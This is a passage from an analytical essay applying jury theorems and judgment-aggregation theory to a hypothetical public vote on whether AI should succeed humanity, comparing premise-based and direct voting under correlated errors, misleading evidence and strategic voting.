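From 101 voters up, every additional hundred multiplies the break-even ratio roughly tenfold at first and about eightfold later. The ratio grows this fast because the effects of independent votes on the odds multiply. A yes from a voter with a competence of 0.6 multiplies the odds in favour of a premise by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and a no divides them by 1.5. Statisticians usually work with the logarithms of these odds, which they can add. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) uses weighting by log-odds as its benchmark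 because it gives the most accurate decision when voters are independent and their reliability is known.

With 101 voters, the correct side leads by about 20 votes on average, which gives odds of about 1.5^20, or 3,300 to 1. With 1,001 voters, the average lead is about 200 votes, and the odds have 36 digits. The break-even ratios are much lower than these odds because they also include the rare close votes, where most mistakes happen.

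The break-even ratio also depends heavily on the other assumptions. With 101 voters, lowering competence from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the ratio from 15 to 1.5, and raising competence to 0.65 increases the ratio to about 340. Nobody could measure voters' competence on machine consciousness precisely enough to tell 0.55 from 0.65. With competence at 0.6, the ratio is 3.6 if each premise has a 20% chance of being true before the vote, and about 62 if that chance is 80%.

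Independence between voters matters most. Suppose that, for each premise, there is a 1% chance that something has misled most of the electorate at once. Each majority is then wrong at least 1% of the time, however many people vote. All three majorities are right at most 97% of the time, so the break-even ratio can never exceed about 33. For L = 50,000, the chance of a wrong majority on each premise would have to be below 1 in 150,000. In theory, fewer than 500 independent voters could achieve that, but a single persuasive and mistaken idea could prevent a real electorate of 100 million from doing so.

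### Voting again after a refusal

The main reason to think a wrong refusal is the lesser error is that voters can revisit it. But each new vote is another chance to approve succession by mistake, and supporters need to win only once because an approval is permanent.

Suppose one premise is false, and 101 voters with a competence of 0.6 use the premise-based procedure. They have a 2% chance of wrongly approving succession. If they vote again after each refusal, with independent errors each time, the probability that they have approved it by the nth vote is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 18% after 10 votes and passes 50% after 35. An electorate that voted every four years would reach that point in less than 140 years.

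In smaller groups, a wrong approval becomes likely after far fewer votes. Eleven such voters wrongly approve 14% of the time under the premise-based procedure, so at least one wrong approval is more likely than not within five votes. Under the conclusion-based procedure they wrongly approve 0.2% of the time, and it takes 324 votes to reach the same point.

Real votes would not be independent, because many of the same people would vote each time and have much the same reasons. Ten refusals in a row would therefore make an eleventh more likely than the calculation assumes. Voters might also learn, and if that halved the risk with every vote, starting from 2%, the total would stay below 4% however many votes were held. But an electorate that changed its mind only because its mood had changed would face the same risk at every vote. Better evidence between votes reduces the risk, so it makes sense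 to hold a new vote when there is something new to consider, and not on a fixed schedule.

Requiring two approvals in a row would help too. If the second vote were independent of the first, the risk of a wrong yes would be 0.04% for each pair of votes, instead of 2% for a single vote. A rightful succession would still pass both votes about 88% of the time, and a failed vote would only delay it.

Repeated voting also weakens the case for the conclusion-based procedure. A wrongful refusal does little harm if a later vote corrects it. The 101 voters using the premise-based procedure would probably correct it at the next vote, since they approve a rightful succession 94% of the time. In a direct vote, they would keep refusing it for as long as their competence stayed at 0.6, even though they could reverse the mistake. Because a wrongful refusal does more harm under a procedure that is unlikely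 ever to correct it, people can't settle how its harm compares with that of a wrongful approval before choosing a procedure.

Somebody also has to choose the ratio L. Alabert and Farré say a group must weigh the two risks before anyone votes, which is reasonable for a court with a settled standard of proof. On succession, enthusiasts might put L near 1 and opponents might put it in the millions. Voters can't express that disagreement on a premise ballot. In a direct vote, each person can apply their own ratio and vote no if they aren't sure enough.

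### The argument from confidence

The earlier voter who was 70% confident of each premise could sensibly accept all three and still reject succession. For a voter who is only 60% confident of each, the chance that all three are true falls to 21.6%, which is too low to justify succession even if a wrong yes and a wrong no were equally bad.

A premise ballot does not record how confident voters are. Suppose everyone in one electorate is 60% sure of each premise, and everyone in another is 95% sure. Both electorates would unanimously support all three premises, so the premise-based procedure would approve succession in both. In a direct vote, the second electorate, whose voters are about 86% sure that AI should succeed humanity, would approve succession if L were 1 and refuse it if L were 9. The first electorate would refuse it either way.

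Defenders of premise voting can reply that the question on the ballot should be whether the voter is at least 97% sure that the successor AI would be conscious, rather than simply whether it would be. A cost ratio of 9 requires roughly that level of confidence. The voter who is 60% sure would then answer no, and so would everyone else in the first electorate.

Voters could also have the option of saying they are too unsure to answer. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that many people decline to express a judgment because they lack confidence, and that this is useful information for a group. Such answers could decide the result on consciousness, since 40% of the Americans in the Sentience Institute's survey were not sure whether sentient AI was possible. If a premise needed a yes from more than half of all voters, not just of those who answered, being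 unsure would have the same effect as voting no.

A demanding question still loses some information. If L is 1, the cut-off for each premise is 79%. A voter who is 99% sure of two premises and 70% sure of the third would have to answer no to the third question, although they are about 69% sure of succession and have good reason to support it. Organisers would also have to choose a value for L to set the cut-off. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) explains that judgments can be likelihoods as well as plain answers. Voters could therefore state their probabilities, but the group would then need a way of combining them.

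A deeper objection to the argument from confidence is that a group can be much surer than any of its members. In the model with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, every voter who accepts a premise should be exactly 60% sure of it. All the voters are therefore in the position of the doubtful voter, and if they voted directly on succession according to their confidence, they would unanimously reject it whether it was right or wrong. Yet when 101 of them vote on the premises, the result is right 98.5% of the time. Requiring each person to be 79% or 97% sure would lose this advantage, because nobody would ever vote yes.

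That reply works only if the voters have different grounds for their 60%. If they all got it from the same article, counting them adds no evidence beyond the article, and the probability that succession is right remains 21.6% however many people say yes.

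## What if voters' mistakes are shared or linked?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that voters are right more than half the time on every premise, that they err independently of each other, and that a voter's mistake about consciousness is unrelated to their answer on extinction. Real electorates could violate all three assumptions, and the consequences differ between premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

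### Worse than a coin toss on one premise

List's results still hold when voters judge some premises better than others, as long as they are right more than half the time on each. A large premise vote still gets every premise right. In a direct vote, strength on some premises can make up for weakness on another. If voters are right 95% of the time about flourishing and extinction but only 60% of the time about consciousness, about 54% of them judge all three correctly (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6), which is enough to approve a rightful succession.

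Not every voter has to do better than chance either. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds when voters differ in competence, as long as their average competence is above one half. If 60% of voters are right about consciousness 40% of the time and the rest are right 70% of the time, the average is 52%, and the majority in a very large electorate will almost certainly be right.

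Problems arise when voters' average accuracy on one premise falls below one half. The table shows a large electorate in a case where the successor AI would not be conscious but the other two premises are true, so the right decision is to refuse.

| Competence on consciousness | Competence on the other two | Accept the Consciousness premise | Vote for succession | Premise-based result | Conclusion-based result |
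|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 40% | 20% | refuse | refuse |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% | 34% | approve | refuse |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 70% | 57% | approve | approve |

In the second row, each premise gets 70% of the vote, so the premise-based procedure wrongly approves succession. The direct vote rejects it, because only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, of voters accept all three premises. The direct vote gets the right result partly because some voters are mistaken about flourishing and extinction. In the third row, voters judge those two premises much better, so fewer have a mistaken reason to vote no, and both procedures wrongly approve succession.

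If all three premises are true and competence on consciousness is still 0.3, only 30% of voters accept the Consciousness premise, so both procedures also wrongly reject succession. With many such voters, premise-based voting approves succession only when the AI is not conscious, so every approval is wrong.

A competence of 0.3 means that voters are usually wrong whether the AI is conscious or not, which would be odd. It is easier to imagine credulous voters, 70% of whom would believe the AI is conscious in either case. Hartmann and colleagues mention, but do not pursue, giving voters one competence for true premises and another for false ones. For these credulous voters, the two competences would be 0.7 and 0.3.

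With credulous voters, a large premise vote approves succession whenever the other two premises are true, and half of those approvals are wrong. The direct vote never approves it. Both procedures are right 87.5% of the time, but the premise vote errs only by wrongly approving succession, and the direct vote only by wrongly refusing it. The direct vote is therefore better if wrongly approving succession is worse than wrongly refusing it. If 70% of voters were instead sure that no machine could be conscious, whatever the truth, both procedures would always refuse.

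In principle, voters who are usually wrong can be useful, but only to someone who knows they are usually wrong. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the best possible decision for an outsider who knows how competent the voters are. The decision was as accurate with a competence of 0.3 as with 0.7, since the outsider can reverse the voters' answers. Anyone who knew that voters were usually wrong about machine consciousness would have little need for the vote.

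A good record on other questions would not show that voters are likely to be right about this one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, describe a group of economists who advise a government. The economists may be right about most economic questions and still miss the recession of 2009, because their data on that question were misleading and their assumptions doubtful.

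Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a set of problems, half of them easy and half hard. Each person gets the easy ones right 99% of the time and the hard ones right 49% of the time, so one person is right 74% of the time overall. A majority vote in a very large group is right on nearly every easy problem and wrong on nearly every hard one, so it is right only about half the time, less often than a single person. If machine consciousness is a hard problem in this sense, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that premise.

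### Evidence that misleads everyone

Voters who are good at judging evidence can still all be wrong if the evidence is misleading. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors would not bring in more evidence.

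Jurors who share the same evidence are not independent in the way the jury theorem requires. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote for innocence. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote wrongly too. If the jurors were independent given the truth, the first ten votes would not change what the observer expects from the eleventh.

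Dietrich and List assume that the truth affects votes only through evidence the jurors share, and that jurors vote independently given that evidence. In their model, competence is the chance that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to match the ideal observer's reading, but that reading may be wrong. The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

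Shared evidence is a more serious problem than voters copying each other, because it changes the limit that the majority's chance of being right approaches as the number of voters grows. In models where opinion leaders sway part of the electorate, that chance usually still approaches certainty, only more slowly, provided the leaders' influence is not too strong.

Voters on succession would share assumptions as well as evidence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that shared assumptions also link voters' mistakes. If everyone assumed that anything that reports pain feels it, or that only living tissue can feel pain, their answers would be right or wrong together.

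A 1% chance of a misled majority on each premise kept the break-even ratio below about 33. Suppose the evidence on each premise has a chance e of being misleading, each premise is true half the time, and the three bodies of evidence are independent. In a very large electorate, a majority is then right about each premise with probability 1 − e, so when all three premises pass, succession is right with probability (1 − e)³. For e = 5% that is 85.7%, or odds of about 6 to 1, so approval is worth the risk only if the cost ratio is below about 6. For small e, the break-even ratio is approximately 1/(3e) − 1, which gives 5.7 here.

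If voters read the evidence with a competence of 0.6, the direct vote never approves. It therefore does better than the premise vote when the harm of a wrong approval, divided by the harm of a wrong rejection, is greater than these odds.

| Chance of misleading evidence on each premise | Chance that succession is right when all three pass | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0% | 33 |
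| 2% | 94.1% | 16 |
| 5% | 85.7% | 6.0 |
| 10% | 72.9% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 51.2% | 1.05 |

With fully independent voters, the break-even ratio is 15 for 101 voters and 4 billion for 1,001. With a 5% chance of misleading evidence, the ratio is about 4.2 for 101 voters and 6.0 for an entire nation, so nearly everything voting can contribute comes from the first few hundred people.

In a very large jury, the size of the majority stops mattering too. Dietrich and List show that a unanimous verdict is then no better evidence of guilt than a majority of the size one would expect from the jurors' competence. They imagine a court that convicts only if the probability of guilt exceeds some threshold, such as 95%. If misleading evidence is common enough, the probability stays below the threshold even when ten million jurors all vote "guilty". Similarly, if the cost ratio is 9, approving succession requires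 a probability above 90%. With e at 5%, a hundred million people could unanimously accept all three premises, and the probability that all three are true would still be 85.7%.

These figures depend on how the misleading evidence is distributed. If a single cause had a 5% chance of reversing the evidence on all three premises at once, a wrongful approval could occur only if all three were false, and the break-even ratio would be 19 instead of 6. The result is worse if the shared influence always favours yes, as a wave of enthusiasm for AI might. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning a majority for every premise, true or not. Succession would then have a 5% chance of being approved in the 87.5% of cases where it is wrong, and the ratio would fall to about 2.9.

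The same wave would have to be much stronger to win a direct vote. If it made each voter 60% likely to accept each premise, the premise vote would approve, but only 22% would vote for succession directly. The direct vote loses this protection if voters read the evidence well. With a competence of 0.9, 73% vote for succession whenever the evidence favours all three premises, so the two procedures approve in the same cases and make the same mistakes.

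Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more general version of the result, in which anything that affects several voters counts as part of the problem they face. They assume that easy problems are at least as common as equally hard ones, so that a competence of 0.6 is at least as likely as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as likely as 0.1. A larger group then does at least as well as a smaller one, but its accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy. If a premise has an 80% chance of being easy, a large electorate has about an 80% chance of getting it right, and for three such premises with independent chances, it has about a 51% chance of getting all three right.

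The handbook chapter *Jury theorems* goes further and says the idea that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications. It adds that this idea has misled the debate by persuading some people that it might be true and others that all arguments based on jury theorems must be faulty.

On this view, improving what voters know helps more than adding voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion before the vote is useful if it turns hard problems into easier ones. Discussion makes voters less independent, which is a drawback in the classical theorem, but they reply that voters already share many influences. A national debate about machine consciousness could expose a misleading experiment or make it more widely known. A good debate would help the premise vote more than the direct vote if most voters remain below the 79% competence that a direct vote needs, because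 the direct vote would then reject AI succession with or without the debate.

### When one voter's answers hang together

The third assumption concerns how one voter's judgments on the different premises are related. List considers the extreme case, in which a voter who is right about one premise is always right about the others. The two procedures then always give the same result. If all three premises are true, each voter accepts either all of them or none, so 60% support for each premise is also 60% support for succession. The direct vote loses its bias towards refusal, and in a large electorate it becomes as reliable as the premise vote.

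Suppose all three premises are true, each voter has a 60% chance of judging any given premise correctly, and mistakes are linked for only some voters. Those voters get all three premises right or all three wrong, while the rest judge each premise independently. Support for succession is 60% in the first group and 21.6% in the second, so the direct vote approves succession only if the first group makes up more than about 74% of the electorate. Each premise gets 60% support whatever the size of the groups. Moderate links therefore mostly preserve the gap between the two procedures.

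Links of this kind could come from general knowledge, since someone who understands AI well may be better at judging both its consciousness and its welfare. People may also reason backwards. A voter who is appalled by the thought of succession may conclude that machines can't really feel anything, and believe it sincerely. (A voter who lies about the premises raises a different problem.)

The effect of voters reasoning backward from a conclusion depends on how many premises they reject. Suppose 45% of voters start from a dislike of succession, and the other 55% judge each premise independently, with a 0.6 probability of being right on each.

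- If the 45% reject all three premises, a true premise gets only 0.55 × 0.6, or 33%, and the premise vote refuses succession even when it is right. This happens whenever more than a sixth of the electorate reasons this way.
- If they all reject only the Extinction premise, that premise fails, with the same result.
- If each of them rejects only one premise and accepts the others, and they divide evenly between the three, a true premise gets 63% and a false one gets 52%.

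In the last case, the premise vote approves succession even if one premise is false, although only about 8% of the electorate is in favour. This happens because each opponent needs only one reason to say no and concedes the other two premises, so every premise gains support from people who strongly oppose the conclusion. A false premise starts to pass once more than 37.5% of the electorate reasons this way. The direct vote rejects succession in all three cases.

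With backward reasoning in mind, Hartmann and colleagues tested their results with correlated premises. They simulated seven voters and two premises, with competences of 3/5 and 2/3 and a 30% chance that the conclusion was true. A number x set how strongly the premises depended on the conclusion. The premises were independent at x = 0.5 and perfectly correlated at x = 0 or 1.

At a competence of 2/3, rules that rely mainly on the premises still did best. At 3/5, Hartmann and colleagues recommend giving the conclusion roughly as much weight as each premise. The direct vote also seemed to do well at 3/5 when x was high, but they attribute most of this to a side effect of raising x from 0 to 1, which lowered the probability of each premise from 70% to 30%. Refusing is right more often when the premises are unlikely. They describe the distortion from correlation as very modest once this effect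 is removed.

The simulation is less reassuring about backward reasoning than it seems, because it contains no voters who reason backwards. Such a voter's mistakes about the two premises are linked, but the simulation links only the truth of the premises and keeps each voter's mistakes independent. The set-up also fits awkwardly with the rule that the conclusion requires both premises, because a true conclusion would then make both premises certain, whatever x was. It makes more sense to read the simulation's "conclusion" as a background condition that makes both premises more or less likely.

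Read that way, it does apply to succession, since the Consciousness and Flourishing premises may be linked in fact. If only conscious beings can flourish, both premises are false for an AI that is not conscious, and the electorate must be wrong about both to approve succession. In the first table, 70% of voters wrongly believe that the AI is conscious. If they judged flourishing separately with a competence of 0.7, only 30% would accept that premise, and the premise-based vote would correctly reject succession.

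However, people are unlikely to judge flourishing so separately. Someone fooled by a machine's talk about its feelings will probably also believe it when it says it is happy. If more than five in seven of those who believe in its consciousness also believe it would flourish, the Flourishing premise gets a majority too, and the second question offers no protection.

### Overruling a unanimous electorate

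Links between answers can also produce premise voting's most uncomfortable result. List illustrates this result with a table of three voters and three premises, applied here to succession.

| Voter | Consciousness premise | Flourishing premise | Extinction premise | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | no | no |
| Karl | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ruth | yes | no | yes | no |
| Result | wins 2 to 1 | wins 2 to 1 | wins 2 to 1 | loses 3 to 0 |

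The premise-based procedure approves a succession that every voter rejects, as with the three employees and the safety device.

With three voters, this pattern can occur even if the model's assumptions hold. If all three premises are true and competence is 0.6, it occurs in about 1.8% of votes. Under the model, the pattern also doesn't justify choosing succession, since three one-vote margins leave succession with only about a 22% chance of being right.

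The conflict is much sharper in a larger group. Suppose 101 voters each reject exactly one premise, with the rejections split as evenly as possible among the three. The premises pass with 67, 67 and 68 votes. By the model's formula, the odds in favour of each premise are more than 600,000 to 1, so succession is almost certainly right. Yet all 101 voters oppose it. Their unanimity carries no weight in the model because the direct vote adds no information once the premise totals are known.

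But the model also implies that this should almost never happen. If all the premises are true, each voter has a 21.6% chance of accepting all three and a 78.4% chance of rejecting succession. The probability that 101 independent voters all reject it is 0.784¹⁰¹, or about 2 in 100 billion. A unanimous refusal is more likely if one of the premises is false, but then that premise would almost never win a majority. So a result like this is strong evidence that the voters' mistakes were not independent, whether or not succession is right.

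Even someone who trusted the model should doubt it after a unanimous rejection. Suppose they had given only a one-in-a-million chance to another explanation, such as that the voters can sense a fault in the proposal without being able to locate it. If unanimous rejection had a one-in-ten chance under that explanation, seeing it would make the explanation nearly 5,000 times as likely as the model. The near certainty that succession was right came from the same model, so they should give that up too.

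The voters may have good reasons to refuse. They might share an objection that the three premises leave out, or each might want much more certainty before ending humanity than before answering a question about machines. They might also be wrong because they all reasoned backwards from the same prejudice. Either way, a premise vote that overrules everyone has lost its main justification, which was that the voters' mistakes were independent and would cancel out.

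Voters' answers can violate the model's independence assumption even when the voters are not unanimous. In the example electorate, 30% accept all three premises, close to the 32.4% expected if answers were independent. But the answers are clearly linked, because 10% reject all three premises, compared with an expected 1.6%, and nobody accepts the Consciousness premise alone, compared with an expected 14.4%. Organisers could run the same check on a real vote if they kept each person's three answers together instead of publishing only the totals.

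### Is there a truth about extinction to find?

All of these calculations assume that voters can be right or wrong about the Extinction premise. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund describes two doubts about treating political questions this way. Some people wonder whether such questions have correct answers, and even if they do, it isn't obvious that ordinary voters would be good at finding them.

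The jury theorem does not require a particular theory of ethics. Dietrich and Spiekermann say that many kinds of objectivity are enough, so long as the correct answer doesn't depend on how people vote. The Extinction premise meets this condition if moral facts exist independently of human opinion. It might also meet it if the correct answer is whatever follows from values that all the voters share, since they could be mistaken about what those values imply.

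Either way, the voters would share an unusually strong influence, because they are all human. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish influences that carry evidence from those that merely push people towards one answer, like bad weather that gives every adviser a headache. Attachment to one's own species could be either. Shiller regards it as a bias. If he is right, most voters may wrongly reject the Extinction premise, and adding voters would only make the wrong result more likely. That would not favour either procedure, though, because the premise would fail and few people would vote for succession, so both procedures would lead to a decision against it.

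On a purely procedural view, the right answer is instead whatever a fair procedure produces. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that this view fits some decisions, but they observe that people who lose a vote often think the majority made a mistake, even when they accept its right to decide. The view is especially unhelpful here because, if both procedures are fair and give opposite results, succession would be both right and wrong. The choice between the procedures would then have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as Pettit's argument that a group should be able to state its reasons.

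If voters treat the Extinction premise as a preference, competence on it has no meaning. The predictions about how often the procedures disagree still hold, because, as Alabert and Farré point out, the formula for how votes will be distributed does not depend on there being a correct answer.

Accuracy on the other two premises still matters. Suppose the successors would be conscious and would flourish, each voter has a 0.6 chance of judging each fact correctly, and 60% of voters are content for humanity to end if both are true. If everyone knew the facts, 60% would vote for succession. A premise vote with many voters also favours succession. In a direct vote, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, are in favour, because most of those who would be content with succession are wrong about at least one fact. Judged by what fully informed voters would choose, the premise vote does better, as it did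 when all three premises had a correct answer.

With 101 such voters, the break-even cost ratio rises from about 15 to 23, because voters can now be wrong about only two premises. This assumes that a majority accepts the Extinction premise, each factual premise is true half the time, and voters make independent mistakes about the factual premises.

But if the Extinction premise records what people value, the 40% in the minority learn only that others care less about humanity's survival than they do. If voters were estimating a fact, disagreement from so many independent people would give the minority reason to think they may be mistaken. On a question of values, they have no error to correct, and the accuracy of the other two votes gives them no reason to accept the end of their species.

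## Could voters or organisers steer the result?

A minority that rejects the majority's values on extinction could also refuse to answer the premise questions honestly. The accuracy figures given so far assume that people report what they believe, even when an honest answer helps bring about an outcome they oppose.

In the example electorate, 70% of voters oppose succession, but premise-based voting approves it if everyone votes honestly. If all the opponents vote no on every premise, only the 30% who support succession vote yes, and succession is rejected. But the published totals then show a 70% majority against the Consciousness premise, which 90% of voters accept. Anyone who later wanted to treat conscious machines as tools could cite that vote.

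### How few false answers it takes

A much smaller group could change the decision. The Flourishing premise has 60% support, so opponents of succession need to lower it by just over 10 points. If slightly more than a third of the extinction objectors (about 10% of the electorate) falsely answered no on flourishing, that premise would fail and the electorate would refuse succession. They would still answer truthfully on consciousness, so support for that premise would stay at 90%.

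A campaign with good polling would therefore target one of the two weaker premises rather than consciousness. An opponent who doesn't know which premise will be close is safest voting no on all three, because an extra no vote can defeat a premise but never help it pass. The decision changes if more than a third of the extinction objectors and flourishing doubters vote this way, and the Consciousness premise fails if more than two thirds do.

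Supporters of succession can't counter this with tactical answers of their own, because an honest supporter already votes yes on every question. So under the basic rule, tactical answers only make refusal more likely.

Under the second connection rule, where either of two reasons about extinction is enough, supporters have the incentive instead. In the earlier example of that rule, each reason had 35% support, so neither passed. If just over 15% of the electorate switched their support from the second reason to the first, succession would pass, and a majority would be recorded as believing that human extinction is not bad.

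### Outcomes and reasons

Whether voters have a motive to lie depends on what they want from the vote. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) distinguish outcome-oriented voters, who care only whether the group's decision on the conclusion matches their own, from reason-oriented voters, who care only whether the group's judgments on the premises match their own. A procedure is strategy-proof for one kind of voter if voters of that kind can never get a result they prefer by giving answers they do not believe.

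The conclusion-based procedure is strategy-proof for both. Each voter answers one question, and a false answer can only push the decision away from what that voter thinks is right.

The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof only for reason-oriented voters, who want the group to agree with them on each premise. If such a voter believes the flourishing premise but votes no on it, the group becomes less likely to agree with them about flourishing, and the results on the other premises don't change, so the voter has no reason to misreport. An outcome-oriented opponent of succession may have a reason, because the same false no might be the deciding vote against it.

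Dietrich and List then show that if all voters are outcome-oriented, the two procedures can be expected to give the same decision. However the others vote, a supporter of succession can do no better than to vote yes on every premise, and an opponent can do no better than to vote no on every premise. If everyone votes this way, each of the three premises gets exactly as many yes votes as succession would get in a direct vote.

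Such tactical voting would remove the premise-based procedure's advantage in accuracy. In the earlier example of 101 voters with a competence of 0.6, accuracy would fall from 98.5% to 87.5%, the same as in a direct vote. A minority of voters can cause much of this loss. When all three premises are true, about 78% of a large electorate with that competence will oppose succession. If slightly more than a quarter of those opponents vote no on every premise, each premise will receive less than half the vote.

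Tactical voting is also a problem for Pettit's argument that voting on premises makes a group state its reasons publicly. If opponents lie on the ballot, the group publishes reasons that its members do not hold. Dietrich and List note that many supporters of deliberative democracy expect people who deliberate to care about reasons, while economists more often assume that people care about outcomes. They regard what motivates people as an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting.

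A more sophisticated rule would not remove the problem entirely. Dietrich and List consider voters who want the group's judgments on both the premises and the conclusion to be as close as possible to their own. They look for a rule that works for any combination of opinions, gives complete and consistent group judgments, allows every proposition to pass or fail, and never rewards these voters for lying. When a conclusion requires several premises, the only such rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's judgments always become the group's. The direct vote avoids this result by leaving the premises undecided.

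### When everyone wants the right answer

Dietrich and List assume that voters have fixed opinions and want them to prevail. Other economists assume that voters all want the correct decision and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Even these voters sometimes have good reason not to vote honestly.

A single ballot changes the result only when the other votes are tied, so a voter who wants the group to be right should ask what would probably be true in that case. Suppose a premise has a 20% chance of being true before anyone votes, and voters have a competence of 0.6. If the others vote honestly and tie, their votes cancel out and the chance is still 20%. The voter's own favourable evidence raises it only to 27%, so this voter should vote no despite that evidence.

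The effect is stronger when a decision must be unanimous. Suppose 12 jurors with a competence of 0.6 try a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can affect the verdict only if the other 11 have voted guilty. If they voted honestly, the odds of guilt are about 58 to 1 even after counting this juror's doubts, so the juror should vote guilty too. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) credits this insight to the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer, and says it explains why unanimity can work badly when jurors vote strategically.

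de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, compare the two procedures for voters of this kind. They look at symmetric equilibria, in which voters with the same evidence follow the same strategy and none of them can expect a better decision by changing their own ballot. They prove that the premise vote can reproduce every symmetric equilibrium of the direct vote.

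The proof uses the same all-or-nothing ballots as before. Given any equilibrium of the direct vote on succession, suppose that everyone who votes yes in it answers yes to all three premises, and everyone who votes no answers no to all three. The group then makes the same decision as in the direct vote. No voter can gain by switching to a mixed ballot, such as yes on two premises and no on flourishing. Because the other voters' ballots are all-or-nothing, either all three premises are tied or none are. When they are tied, a mixed ballot leads to refusal, just as three noes would. If that improved the decision, voting no would also have improved it in the direct vote, which would then not have been an equilibrium.

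The best equilibrium of the premise vote is therefore at least as good as the best equilibrium of the direct vote. This holds for any connection rule, any distribution of evidence and any difference in how bad the two errors are, as long as the voters agree on that difference. Voters may still not find the best equilibrium. For instance, if everyone always votes no, no single voter can change the result, so ignoring all the evidence is also an equilibrium.

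### A gain that shrinks as the group grows

An example with three voters shows that the premise vote can do strictly better. The group should act if at least two of three premises, A, B and C, are true. There is a 40% chance that only A and C are true, a 15% chance that only A is true and a 15% chance that only C is true. When A and C are both true, each voter has a 50% chance of seeing that both are true, a 25% chance of seeing only A and a 25% chance of seeing only C. Voters see every other situation correctly.

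In a direct vote, an honest voter who sees only A would vote no, because the chance that the group should act is 40%. But that vote changes the result only if the other two voters are split, and honest voters would never split if only A were true, because all three would see that. A split therefore means that A and C are both true, so the voter should vote yes. If everyone always reasoned this way, though, the group would wrongly act whenever only one premise was true. The best strategy is for voters who see only one true premise to vote yes one time in five, which leaves the group wrong 17.2% of the time.

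Honest premise voting lowers this to 12.5%, because a voter who misses C still adds a correct vote for A. De Clippel and Eliaz count each error as a loss of one half, so they report the gain as 0.0235.

The gain almost always vanishes in large groups. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes an earlier result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer that, on a single question, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows if voters follow their equilibrium strategies, but not if they vote truthfully. De Clippel and Eliaz prove a similar result for direct votes on a conclusion with several premises.

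In the model of succession, with a competence of 0.6 and all three premises true, only 21.6% of voters honestly favour succession. Suppose instead that voters who accept all three premises say yes, those who accept exactly two say yes 76% of the time, and the rest say no. Support for succession is then about 54% if every premise is true and 45% if one is false, so a large enough direct vote gets the answer right. With 101 voters it is right about 91% of the time, compared with 98.5% for honest premise voting. With 1,001 voters it is right 99.9% of the time.

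The result holds only if voters' evidence is independent given the truth. It can also fail when the evidence in a case where the group should refuse looks like a blend of the evidence in two cases where it should approve. Support in a direct vote lies between its levels in those two cases, so a group that approves in both will wrongly approve in the third. De Clippel and Eliaz construct an example in which the premise vote still gets all three right, but show that such cases almost never arise.

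### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

Voters with a shared aim would not need these calculations if the voting rule made honesty their best strategy. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, looked for rules under which honest voting is an equilibrium and makes the best possible use of all the voters' evidence. In some but not all cases, a quota rule meets both conditions. It accepts each premise whose share of yes votes passes a set level.

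Simple majorities often fail this test for succession. Suppose there are 101 voters with a competence of 0.6, and three premises that each have a 50% chance of being true. A voter's answer on consciousness decides the result only if the other two premises pass and the other 100 voters are evenly split on consciousness. In that case, if the voter's own evidence supports all three premises, succession is right with a probability of about 58%. That justifies answering yes if wrongly approving succession is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. But if wrongful approval is more than about 1.4 times as bad, the voter should answer no whatever the evidence.

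A higher quota can restore honest voting. Suppose the vote is on a single premise and a wrong yes is 9 times as bad as a wrong no, so a voter should vote yes only if the odds that the premise is true exceed 9 to 1. If passing requires 54 of the 101 votes, a voter's ballot matters only when the others are split 53 to 47 in favour. The odds are then about 17 to 1 if the voter's own evidence is favourable and about 7.6 to 1 if it is unfavourable, so the voter can vote as that evidence suggests. To set the quota, however, organisers would need to know the voters' competence and how much worse a wrong yes is than a wrong no, and they know neither for succession.

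Honest voting is harder to secure when the premises are linked. Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, reports that a rule that makes honest voting efficient always exists for two independent issues. If one combination of answers is impossible, no such rule exists for voters who want the group to judge both issues correctly. This applies to succession if flourishing requires consciousness, because the successors could not then flourish without being conscious. A voter could still have evidence that the successors would flourish and separate evidence that they would not be conscious, but could not report both on an honest ballot.

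The obstacle disappears if voters care only about reaching the right decision and not about the reasons, because the group can then drop the consciousness question.

### Would voters on succession share an aim?

A vote on succession would look more like Dietrich and List's model than De Clippel and Eliaz's shared-aim model. De Clippel and Eliaz's voters agree on the connection rule and on how bad each error would be, but people disagree on both when it comes to succession. If the Extinction premise expresses a preference, voters also have no common truth to seek. And a direct vote reaches the right answer in the shared-aim model only if many people who reject a premise vote for succession anyway. It is hard to imagine someone who thinks human extinction would be intolerable voting for succession three times out of four because of what a tie would imply about other people's evidence.

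The shared-aim model suits a small panel of scientists judging whether a particular AI is conscious. They might care more about getting the answer right than about winning, and could agree in advance on how to vote.

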